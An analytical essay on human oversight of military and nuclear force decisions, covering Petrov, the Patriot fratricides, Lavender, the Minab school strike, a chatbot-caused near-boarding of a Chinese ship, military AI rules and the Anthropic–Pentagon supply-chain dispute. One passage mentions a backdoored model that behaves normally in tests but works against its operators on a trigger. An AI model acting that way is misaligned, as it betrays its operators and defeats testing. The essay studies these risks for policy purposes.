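The claim that Stanislav Petrov alone prevented a war is harder to support, because he had no authority to launch. If he had reported an attack, his superiors would still have had to decide what to do, and they might have waited for the radars, which detected nothing. He gained time for a second source of evidence to settle the question, and it was partly luck that he was on duty.

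The United States now compares data from heat-detecting satellites with data from ground radars. According to Knight-Boyle, the radars can detect long-range missiles about ten minutes after launch. That leaves some 20 minutes before missiles from Russia would land, but only about five for missiles from a nearby submarine. A president could also order a launch before the radar data arrive. In 2018 an emergency worker in Hawaii mistakenly sent the public a false missile alert. The military had detected no missile, yet the correction took 38 minutes to reach people's phones, longer than a missile from Russia would take to arrive.

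### AI in warning and command

Most experts agree that AI should never launch nuclear weapons, and governments' pledges to keep people in control focus on that danger. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025) argues that letting AI launch weapons is fairly easy to prohibit. Shanahan, the retired general who rejected the proposed American dead hand in 2019, worries more about AI outside the nuclear system that shapes how a leader understands a crisis.

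An image-recognition model used for ordinary intelligence, for instance, could mistake some trucks for missile launchers. A language model might summarize this as a sign of mobilization, and a third system might raise its estimate of the chance of attack. An adviser would see three systems agree, although all three relied on the same mistake. The president might not know that AI had been involved. Finding every such path would be difficult, since the Air Force alone owns more than 100 nuclear command and communication systems and exchanges information with many others. Shanahan wants analysts to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options, and he wants militaries to study how errors could spread between systems.

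He writes that there is no evidence that any nuclear state intends to put AI directly into these systems or into formal nuclear decisions. But he quotes the head of US Strategic Command, who told senators in March 2025 that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making." The two statements are consistent only if "directly" excludes software that advises people.

Shanahan also considered the language models of 2025 too brittle and opaque to trust with intelligence analysis for nuclear decisions. Models have since improved a great deal, but there are still no real nuclear attacks to test them on. More capable AI could make false alarms more dangerous. If it could reliably find submarines, the countries that own them could no longer count on them to survive a first strike, and would have more reason to launch on an early warning or delegate launch authority in advance.

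AI could also improve early warning, which Shanahan lists among its possible benefits. An AI system that read only radar or seismic data, and reported separately from the satellite system, could be the kind of second source that Petrov lacked. A system that combined all the data into a single estimate might be more accurate on average, but officers would have nothing to check it against.

### Eighty-one years without a launch

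No country is known to have used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. This is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If the chance of nuclear use had been 2 percent every year, the world would still have had about a 20 percent chance of getting through 81 years without it. At 1 percent a year, the chance would have been 44 percent. Even if the true risk was much lower, the command arrangements may not be the reason, since leaders may never have wanted to use the weapons.

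Secrecy makes comparisons between countries even harder. The first documents proving that American presidents had pre-delegated nuclear authority became public in 1998, and researchers did not publish the Furtherance orders until 2012. Anyone who used public sources to compare the American and Soviet systems during the Cold War would have missed some of the most important rules.

The record is much more informative about the lower levels of command than about the top. Crews in several countries have stood watch over nuclear weapons every day for decades, and none is known to have launched without authority. The two-person rule and the locks have therefore had a very large number of chances to fail, although presumably few of those officers wanted to start a war. The top level has been tested far less often. The public record contains a handful of serious false alarms and no case in which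 a leader gave a launch order and others had to decide whether to obey.

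## The record of AI and automated systems in recent wars

Nuclear command has a long history but very few launch decisions to learn from. Conventional wars involve thousands of decisions to use force, and software now helps with many of them. Four episodes show how such decisions can go wrong: Patriot missile batteries firing on allied aircraft in 2003, Israel's Lavender target list in Gaza, the American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, and the near-interception of a Chinese ship. Official inquiries examined the Patriot cases, but most of what the public knows about the other three comes from journalists and anonymous officials.

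### Patriot batteries and allied aircraft

Patriot is an American ground-based system that shoots down missiles and aircraft. Its software classifies each object on the radar by features such as speed and flight path, and it can recommend a shot or fire automatically. On March 23, 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado jet returning to base, killing both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry (2004) found that the software had classified the descending jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes on radars. The criteria for that class covered missiles from all over the world and were too broad for the threat from Iraq.

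The battery's small crew was the only check on the software before launch. They had about a minute to decide, and they believed the missile was heading toward them.

The crew had little independent information. They sent the jet an electronic "friend or foe" query but got no reply, probably because the jet's equipment had failed. The battery also lacked the codes for one type of query. The battery's own communications equipment was still in transit, so the crew relied on a radio relay through another battery and couldn't see the wider air picture.

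Nothing stopped the error. The board found that the crew's training had covered generic threats more than false alarms, and had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the jet once its flight path changed.

Ten days later, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot. This time the system had mistaken the jet for a ballistic missile, so fixing the criteria for anti-radiation missiles would not have saved him. In a third incident, a Patriot radar locked onto an American F-16, whose pilot fired at the radar and destroyed it.

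In 2005, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in Iraq. It judged the system a success against Iraqi missiles but criticized how automatic it was and wanted operators to have more control. Patriot's designers had prepared for heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq it engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Under those conditions, a system that mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile once in 10,000 sorties would do so about four times, and nearly a third of its missile alerts would be false.

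The batteries ran the same software, so every battery could make the same classification error. They shared too little information, so an isolated crew had little to help it catch the error.

### The Lavender list

In April 2024, the Israeli magazine *+972* and its Hebrew partner Local Call published an investigation based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. According to the officers, a machine-learning system called Lavender rated nearly everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 by how likely they were to be a militant. Early in the war that followed Hamas's attack of October 7, 2023, it marked as many as 37,000 people, a number that depended on where commanders set the threshold.

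An officer had to approve each target, but one source described spending about 20 seconds on each, mainly to check that the person was a man. At that rate, one officer could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours.

The officers reportedly didn't have to look at the raw intelligence behind a name, so they had almost no independent information. The army had checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found that the system was right about 90 percent of the time. If the same error rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people on it had little or no connection to a militant group. The magazine's examples included police officers, relatives of militants and people who shared a militant's name. Checking for a man's voice would catch a woman using a militant's phone, but it would miss most of these people.

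The check that failed to stop the errors therefore mostly tested for something else. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) distinguishes time shortages imposed by the situation, as in a missile attack, from those created by commanders. It puts the Gaza reports in the second group. Officers told the magazines that their superiors judged them by how many targets they produced, and one compared the work to a factory.

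Amoroso and colleagues also point to an imbalance of blame. An officer who wrongly overrides the system is personally responsible, while one who accepts bad advice can blame the system. An officer may therefore approve a target despite doubts, and better evidence might not be enough to prevent this.

The Israeli army disputes this account. It said it does not use an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is a terrorist. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people approved for attack, and said that analysts must examine each target independently under international law.

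The disagreement is partly about what to call the system, since officers can use a database as a target list if it ranks people by how likely they are to belong to a militant group. The more important dispute is over how officers used it in practice. Even if a rule requires an independent examination, officers may spend only 20 seconds on it, and nobody outside the army has seen records that would show how long the checks took. The 10 percent error rate comes from the same anonymous officers, though Amoroso and colleagues treat it as known.

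### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. Airwars (2026), a group that investigates civilian deaths, has identified at least 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children. Some earlier counts put the death toll at 175 or more.

The school stood next to a base of the Revolutionary Guards' navy and had once been part of it. The New York Times (2026) used satellite images to show that a fence had separated the two between 2013 and 2016. The watchtowers had also been removed, three public entrances opened, a sports field painted on the asphalt and the walls painted blue and pink. The United States is the only country in the war that uses Tomahawk missiles, and a verified video shows one hitting the base.

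Officials told the newspaper in March that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible. The government has not formally accepted blame, and President Trump at first said Iran had done it.

Most of what the public knows about the cause comes from anonymous officials. They told The New York Times that the Defense Intelligence Agency had sent US Central Command, which runs the war, information that labeled the building a military target. Central Command's officers then used this outdated information to produce coordinates.

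Many people were in a position to check that label before the missile was launched. The two intelligence agencies involved have dozens or even hundreds of analysts at the military's commands. Officers are supposed to check old target data against new imagery, and Central Command is supposed to verify what it receives.

A separate surveillance tool had also picked up the changes at the site, but its findings never reached the target database, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), which summarizes reporting by CNN.

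The database contained a warning that the information was old. Cohen, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, reports that CNN's sources said senior commanders bypassed such warnings for "expediency." Another summary of CNN's reporting, *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (Yuan, 2026), from the Chinese state agency Xinhua, adds that the Pentagon's leaders were pressing for targets. Analysts first updated the mobile targets that most threatened American forces, such as aircraft and missile launchers. Many lower-priority targets, including the site in Minab, kept their old data.

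If this account is right, people overrode a machine's warning, so the error was not the kind of automation bias that experimenters have measured. But so many targets carried the warning that it may have done little to make the school stand out.

#### What Maven did

Palantir's Maven Smart System combines data from satellites, drones and intelligence reports to help officers find and manage targets. Its part in the Minab strike is disputed. Investigators considered whether AI was to blame, and officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and that a common human error was more likely. Central Command declined to comment when The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) asked about AI. Keating (2026) writes in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* that the strike was probably due to outdated data fed into Maven, which would mean the software passed on the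 error but did not create it.

The same mistake can happen without AI. In 1999, during the Kosovo war, the CIA used old maps and wrongly identified the Chinese embassy in Belgrade as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed the CIA had verified the site, and the resulting airstrike killed three Chinese citizens.

Maven's effect on the pace of strikes is clearer. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, O'Connor (2026) reports that it helped the United States and Israel hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds, and that the total reached 13,000 within a month. Even an error rate of 0.1 percent would mean that 13 of those targets were wrong.

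But the pace doesn't fully explain why nobody checked the school. If an analyst needs 30 minutes to compare one fixed target with a recent satellite image, checking 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, or about an eight-hour day for 63 analysts. The real figure may be much higher, and the analysts were also busy with moving targets. Still, the United States and Israel chose when to start the war, so they created some of the time pressure themselves.

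The military had also cut the staff whose job was to prevent such mistakes. According to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm had gone from ten people to one, and the military restored only a handful of positions during the war.

O'Connor's article also bears on the claim that the faster side wins. Nearly nine months after the opening strikes, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and the few tankers that risked passing through the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory." One war can't refute the claim, since a slower campaign might have gone worse. But commanders could not learn from the software whether hitting more targets would achieve their aims.

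#### Changes since the strike

Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*. Keating reports that Palantir has also changed Maven to recheck the underlying intelligence before making a recommendation.

These changes could help if the software compares each target with recent images. A program that checked images of the Minab site from late 2025 could have detected people playing in the schoolyard. The changes would help much less if the software only rereads the same database. And if commanders did bypass the earlier warnings, they could bypass a better one too. A stronger design would block a strike on any fixed target with outdated data until a named officer had looked at a new image and signed for the strike. This would delay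 some valid strikes, but a fixed target such as a naval base would still be there.

### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the same war, an American intelligence report wrongly warned that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons program. CNN revealed the incident on September 18 in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), citing four people familiar with it.

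An analyst at Special Operations Command gave a chatbot intelligence about a Chinese ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo, according to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026). The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, and circulated it.

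The second step added no evidence, but it made the claim look more reliable. Suppose standard reports are right 95 percent of the time and a chatbot's answers to such questions 70 percent. An officer who can't tell them apart will trust a chatbot's answer as much as a standard report, though it is six times as likely to be wrong. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now directs a wargaming program at Stanford, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question their sources. She thinks AI makes it easier to feel confident while seeing less of where the data come from.

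CNN didn't establish how many people handled the report, but they evidently included the analyst, the officials who planned an interception, and the forces assigned to it. Two of CNN's sources said armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and the other two said military aircraft were already in the air. Until late in the process, all the information anyone in this chain had about the cargo seems to have come from the report.

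The operation stopped after officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence and found that the chatbot had misidentified the material. According to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), this happened shortly before the planned boarding.

CNN couldn't find out what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. The public also doesn't know why officials took the closer look, or whether any rule required it. Accounts differ on who found the mistake. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits an analyst at Special Operations Command, while the other summaries of CNN's story credit officials who reviewed the intelligence. One anonymous source judged that the report "almost started a war." China might have responded to a boarding with a protest, but a firefight at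 sea could have been much harder to contain.

### Why the ship was spared and the school was not

In all four episodes, at least one person could have stopped the use of force. The episodes differed in whether that person had evidence from outside the system that made the mistake, and used it in time.

| Episode | Where the error began | Evidence that could have exposed it | Did it reach the decision in time? |
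|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | Software criteria that were too broad | The wider air picture | No, the battery lacked its own link |
| Lavender (as reported) | A statistical rating of each person | The raw intelligence on that person | Rarely, because officers didn't have to look |
| Minab | An outdated database entry | Recent satellite images | No, although they existed |
| Chinese ship | A chatbot's reading of a manifest | The underlying intelligence | Yes, with aircraft already airborne |

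The Minab strike had to go through far more people than a Patriot launch, yet the result was no better. A chain with many people can still depend on one unchecked source. Suppose that 80 percent of target errors are visible in the paperwork and that each of five officers catches half of the visible ones. Together they would miss 22.5 percent of all errors, made up of 2.5 percent that the paperwork shows and 20 percent that it doesn't. Ten more officers reading the same paperwork would reduce the total to about 20 percent. One officer who looks at a new satellite image and catches 90 percent of the errors that the first five missed would reduce it to about 2 percent.

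The officials who saved the ship did something similar by going back to the intelligence itself. Another signature on the report would have added nothing. In 1983, Petrov also waited for evidence that his satellites couldn't supply.

The comparison isn't entirely fair to the people who planned the Minab strike. Boarding a Chinese ship was a single, unusual operation with obvious political risks, so senior officials were likely to pay attention to it. The school was one of more than 1,000 targets that day, and on paper it looked like part of a naval base. Officials will probably look most closely at decisions that already seem dangerous, so routine targets need a check that doesn't depend on someone becoming suspicious.

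The ship incident was also a close call. If someone took a closer look only because a senior person felt uneasy, the same arrangement might fail next time. A second analyst could have compared the chatbot's answer with the manifest before the report left the office, which would have been safer and taken less effort.

### Many tools and no common check

The near-interception complicates the case for distributed control, because the military's use of AI was already distributed. CNN found that different parts of the military and the intelligence agencies use different AI tools under different safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying the tools' output. The Pentagon wants to use AI more widely. In a memo on its January 2026 AI strategy, it promised to give three million civilian and military personnel access to leading models at every level of classification, according to The Jerusalem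 Post.

Spreading AI this way has one advantage of a distributed design, since a flaw in one tool won't mislead every office. But at the assessment stage it works like a rule that lets any one party act, because a single analyst can put a false claim into circulation. Each additional user is another possible source of false claims. If 1 percent of those three million people each wrote one intelligence report a month with AI, and one report in 10,000 contained a dangerous but convincing error, about three such reports would enter circulation every month.

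The lack of a shared rule for checking AI tools matters more here than the number of tools. The military could let each office choose its own software and still require every report to state how its author used AI, link each claim to the original intelligence, and name a second person who had read that intelligence. Readers could then once again infer something about a report's reliability from its format. In the ship's case, officials learned that AI had been involved only when they examined the report more closely.

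A common standard can also spread a mistake, as the Patriot batteries' shared criteria did. A standard for how to check a claim is less likely to do this than a standard for what counts as a threat, because people who follow the same procedure can still consult different evidence and reach different conclusions. But if the shared procedure has a gap, every office will have the same gap.

### The errors nobody hears about

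These cases are a poor guide to how often human checks work, because errors that someone catches rarely become public. The public learned about the Minab strike because it killed more than 150 people in a place where families and journalists could document it, and about the ship because several people talked to CNN months after the event.

Checks on targeting can look worse than they are when their failures are more likely to become public than their successes. Suppose a military makes 100 serious targeting errors and its checks catch 95 of them. If outsiders learn about four of the five errors that got through but only one of the 95 that were caught, the public record will contain four failures and one success. A reader might conclude that the checks work 20 percent of the time, when the true figure is 95 percent.

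The record can also omit failures. If Lavender wrongly marked a man as a militant and a strike killed him, the army may have counted him as a militant afterward. A wrong target in a remote area may never be discovered. The missing cases therefore bias the record in both directions, and nobody outside these militaries can say which effect is larger.

Militaries could estimate the true rate from their own files by counting the targets officers rejected and the reasons they gave, and by reviewing a random sample of the targets they approved. The handling of the Minab strike is discouraging in this respect. Cohen reports that by early July the Pentagon had not ordered the detailed intelligence review that normally follows a strike of this importance. One US official said a separate, independent investigation was meant to replace it. That investigation's initial findings reached Central Command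 in April, but sources said the command had let only a handful of officers see what the investigators learned from interviews, while other commanders were still choosing targets in Iran.

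## What laws, agreements and contracts require

The most common requirement in the rules on military AI is that a person take part. The strike on the school in Minab met this requirement because people approved it. Very few rules require a second person to check the decision, and even fewer require that person to have different information from the first. The main exception is the two-person rule for nuclear weapons, which is older than modern AI and covers how crews carry out an order but not whether the president should give it.

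| Rule | Legal force | What it requires of people | More than one check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon Directive 3000.09 | Binds the US military, but the Pentagon can rewrite it | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | Three officials approve some new weapons, but not each use |
| Section 1638 of the US defense act for fiscal year 2025 | Statement of policy in a statute | "Positive human actions" to carry out a president's nuclear decision | No |
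| US-China statement, 2024 | Political promise | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | No |
| Pledges by seven nuclear-armed states | Political promises | Human control, in varying words | No |
| UN General Assembly resolution, 2025 | Recommendation | Human control of nuclear command systems | No |
| UN talks on autonomous weapons | No rules yet | Undecided | Undecided |

### Three approvals for a weapon

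Directive 3000.09 is the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons. The version in force in spring 2026, dated January 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." The word "appropriate" leaves the military to decide how much judgment is enough, and judgment is a looser requirement than control. A commander who decides where, when and why to release a weapon may satisfy the rule even if the weapon then picks its own targets.

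The directive does require several people to agree at two earlier points. Before the military formally develops certain autonomous weapons, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve. Before it fields them, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman must all approve. This unanimity rule applies to choosing weapons, not to individual attacks.

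Three officials must approve a weapon under this review, but the deputy secretary of defense alone can waive the review for "urgent military need." The directive also exempts some supervised weapons that defend bases and ships against sudden attacks, probably including Patriot. The three officials may not be very independent of one another, since the president chose all of them and they are likely to read the same test results. Congress has no vote, but a 2023 law requires the Pentagon to tell it about any change to the directive within 30 days.

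A bigger gap is that the directive covers weapons but not decision-support systems, as IAPS points out. That leaves out Maven and the chatbot that misread the Chinese ship's manifest. IAPS wants the Pentagon to add such systems to the directive, name one person as accountable for each engagement that involves them, and have operators review every AI-generated target at each stage. Naming one person could stop officers from blaming the software, but it doesn't add a second judgment. Several reviews also help little if every reviewer reads the same outdated file.

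### Human control of nuclear weapons

Section 1638 makes it US policy that AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" when the military carries out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. A positive action is something a person does, such as turning a key, so a system that launched weapons unless an officer canceled the launch would conflict with the policy. But the phrase does not cover how the president reaches the decision, so a president acting alone on one system's estimate would comply with it.

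A person can also take the step that leads to firing without deciding to fire. After a Patriot battery shot down the British Tornado in 2003, the Army ordered launchers kept on standby so that firing would take a deliberate human step. According to ARI, in the second fatal shootdown a tactical director ordered the launchers to ready status, intending only to prepare them, and the system fired automatically. The director either didn't know that it would or forgot under pressure.

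The defense act for the following year set up a team to develop a standard way of assessing the military's AI models, according to IAPS. Standard assessments could improve the advice commanders get, but they don't require anyone else to approve how commanders act on it.

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons." They didn't define control or agree on any way to verify it. Jensen and colleagues count seven of the nine nuclear-armed states as having made such a promise in some form: the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan. Their count leaves out Israel and North Korea.

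The promises cover different stages of a nuclear decision. In 2022, the United States, Britain and France promised human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions about nuclear use. "Informing" includes the assessment stage, where a faulty satellite could mislead everyone. The statement by Biden and Xi covers only the decision itself. Even the broader promise allows AI to do much of the work, because an analyst who skims the software's summary is arguably involved. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) quotes the head of US Strategic Command as saying in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission and helped it interpret "vast data streams."

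None of these promises specifies how many people must be in control or what they must know. A president with sole launch authority satisfies them, and so would the few officers in Perimetr's bunker. Other countries can't check whether a government is keeping its promise, because they can't inspect its command software. The last treaty that capped the American and Russian arsenals expired early in 2026, so the two countries no longer have such a treaty to add inspections to.

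In late 2025, the UN General Assembly passed a nonbinding resolution urging nuclear-armed states to declare that command systems using AI will stay under human control and won't independently initiate a decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States and Russia voted against it, although both say that people will keep control.

### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. In 2023 they told a group of experts to formulate "elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature," according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). By September 2026, more than 70 states considered the group's text a good enough basis for negotiations.

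The final text was weaker than many had wanted. A South Korean magazine article, 한겨레21's *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), reports that it no longer included wording on human control and protection. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says that the text didn't reflect all the progress in the talks but was sufficient to start negotiating a treaty.

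In October, a Peruvian ambassador proposed finishing a draft protocol by 2028, with 15 days of negotiations in each of the next two years. A group of seven countries wanted to finish a year earlier (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

The CCW's review conference in November agreed to much less. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the wording changed on the last night. At around 2 a.m., under the draft, states would still "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions." Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3:30, the draft used "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

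The expert group has two years, 2027 and 2028, to write a text, and states will decide only afterward whether it should be binding. The United States favored voluntary norms during the conference, while Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Switzerland, which chaired the conference, called the result a "significant step forward." The International Committee of the Red Cross said it regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. Løvold, a critic of the outcome, thinks states serious about a treaty will have to pursue it elsewhere.

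The CCW conference decides by consensus, so any one of its 128 member states can block a decision. If each state independently had only a 1 percent chance of objecting, they would reach consensus about 28 percent of the time. Real objections aren't random, and the states with the most to lose from a treaty can veto it.

Even a binding treaty might not require more than one check. The Red Cross wants rules that preserve "meaningful human control," which concerns how well a person can judge and intervene, so one well-informed operator could provide it. The UN defines autonomous weapons as those that identify, select and attack targets without human intervention. A treaty limited to weapons that meet this definition could fail to cover an officer who spends 20 seconds approving each name on a machine's list, because that officer is intervening, at least formally.

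### A five-second minimum

ARI's April 2026 proposal for a legal minimum of human involvement would give a person at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous system could use lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule when a mission required it, but they would have to notify Congress. Defensive systems that must act without delay would be exempt.

ARI bases the five-second figure on research into how quickly people grasp a situation, including a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars. People given less than about three seconds understand almost nothing. Their understanding improves until about seven seconds, after which extra time helps less. ARI argues that training and better displays can't help an operator who has no time to use them, but it doesn't claim that five seconds guarantees good judgment.

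The five-second minimum is hard to defend, partly because of ARI's own evidence. ARI argues that when an engagement lasts ten seconds or less, an operator can't process and override a recommendation, so manual control means little. The minimum would still permit engagements that short. At five seconds each, one officer could approve all 37,000 names on the reported Lavender list in about 51 hours. At the 20 seconds that one Israeli source described, it would take four times as long. The exemption for urgent defense would probably also cover Patriot, the source of ARI's main examples.

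Hill and Gerras argue that a person who can't keep up with the machine adds delay without adding judgment, and that applies here too. If 30 drones attack and one officer must consider each separately for five seconds, the last decision comes after 150 seconds. If the officer may consider all 30 together in five seconds, each gets a sixth of a second. A strict rule would also make a weapon useless whenever an enemy jammed its link to the operator, which ARI acknowledges is the strongest case for autonomy. The waiver leaves the choice to the commander, who is likely to want the weapon to work.

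The proposal's more useful effect may be to make commanders explain to Congress why they want to do without human approval in combat, which ARI's rule would make the default. Today the US military can field an autonomous weapon once it has passed the Pentagon's review. The explanations would give people outside the chain of command a record of how often commanders go without approval, although they would usually see it after the attack.

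ARI also wants the Pentagon to certify AI systems before it buys them. Each would come with a document listing its training data, its known failures and the uses for which it isn't certified. ARI gives the example of Maven's image-recognition software, which developers first trained on images from the Middle East. It was of little use in Ukraine until they added images from there. A list of approved environments could have warned users. This would probably matter more than five seconds for preventing errors like the one in Minab, where people did have time, provided someone also kept the data current.

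### The dispute over Claude

A military's suppliers can also set limits through their contracts and how they train their models. Anthropic began providing Claude for American intelligence and defense work in November 2024 through a partnership with Palantir and Amazon. In July 2025 it announced an agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million.

Anthropic wanted assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the government refused to accept any restrictions. In early 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can exclude a company from defense work. At about the same time, Central Command was using Claude in the war on Iran.

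Courts have since ruled differently on two designations made under different laws. In August, a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25, a federal appeals court upheld the other, 2–1. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The September ruling still stood in mid-November.

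### A security risk or an outside check

The government's argument doesn't depend on Anthropic having bad intentions. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) describes how ordinary business decisions can give a supplier power over military decisions. A supplier can build refusals into a model or change the model's behavior with an update. It can gain bargaining power by threatening to withdraw the service, even if it never withdraws it. It may know why the model refused an officer's request when the officer can't find out. Over time, officers may come to expect only what the model allows.

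IAPS also raises the possibility that someone could tamper with a model so that it behaves normally in tests but works against its operators when it receives a particular signal. Anyone who broke into the supplier's systems might be able to do this to every military unit that uses the model. That makes the supplier a hidden node of the kind Torges worries about, and voters can't remove its managers.

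The opposite view is that a supplier's limits are a check on the government. Officers and cabinet members who object to an order usually serve under the leader who gave it, while a company does not. Anthropic's two limits also covered machines that can fight without soldiers and surveillance of the country's own people, both of which matter for the coup scenarios. As AI replaces people who could have refused an order, its suppliers may be among the few parties still able to refuse.

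This check is only partial, because a contract rules out kinds of use and can't catch a mistake within a permitted use. Neither of Anthropic's limits would have stopped officers from striking the school in Minab based on old data. The company may not see how the military uses its model on classified networks, and it can drop a limit when a large contract is at stake. A supplier is also not fully independent, since the government can punish it for refusing, as the designation shows.

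Both views have some merit because they concern different powers. When a contract states a limit openly, the government knows in advance what it can't do, and it can reject the terms and buy elsewhere. The power to alter or switch off a model during a war is far more dangerous, whoever has it. A government could accept the limit but remove the supplier's ability to interfere, for instance by running a fixed copy of the model on its own computers. The supplier could then sue over a breach of contract, but it couldn't disable the system in battle. The copy would keep any refusals learned in training, though officers could discover many of them through testing.

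The most important limits would be better set in law than in contracts. Congress could ban a use of AI no matter which company supplies the system, and voters could hold members of Congress responsible. Without such a law, the limits depend on what each company can negotiate.

### What replaceable models can and cannot do

Wei and Shu's answer is what they call decision sovereignty, meaning that the state keeps authority over how it uses AI even when companies supply the models. The state would control six things:

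- which outputs may inform which actions
- which model handles each task
- when to change or restore a version
- when the system refuses a request or refers it upward
- the records of what happened
- the final approval of any action

In this arrangement, state-owned software would label incoming data by source, send each task to a commercial model for analysis and convert the answers to a common format. The software would also apply the state's rules, keep a log and pass the results to people, who alone could order an action. If a supplier withdrew its model, the state could replace it without rebuilding the rest. Wei and Shu's test is whether a mission could continue after one supplier changed its policy, withdrew its service or failed certification.

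This is a sensible way to reduce dependence on one company, but nobody has tested the design. Wei and Shu present it as a concept and keep the internal methods secret. Shu also belongs to an institute named after the framework the design is based on.

A military would also need to test a replacement model beforehand, under the same conditions, even if the models shared a common format. In Payne's wargames, Claude and GPT-5.2 reacted very differently to deadlines, so a military that switched models during a crisis would get a system that behaved differently.

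A military that switches from one AI model to another still relies on a single model for each decision. To get a second opinion, it would have to run both models on the same case and act on their disagreements. Even then, models from different suppliers share many mistakes. Wei and Shu's design allows several models to run at once but does not require it.

A government's ability to switch suppliers can weaken the check that suppliers provide. Suppose a government wants to use AI for something improper, and each of three suppliers independently has a 50 percent chance of refusing. A government tied to one supplier is stopped half the time, but one that can switch freely among all three is stopped only if they all refuse, which happens 12.5 percent of the time. Being able to switch also helps the government when the use is legitimate. If each supplier independently has a 10 percent chance of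 wrongly refusing, all three refuse only once in a thousand cases.

The design moves the remaining power into the state's own software. Whoever controls that software decides which model sees a warning, when the system refuses and which cases reach a senior officer. If one office can change all of this, the military has replaced a single point of failure at the supplier with one at headquarters, where a leader planning a coup could reach it more easily. Wei and Shu's layers would be safer if different bodies controlled them. For example, changing the refusal rules could require approval from someone the commander can't dismiss, and an outside inspector could hold a copy of the log.
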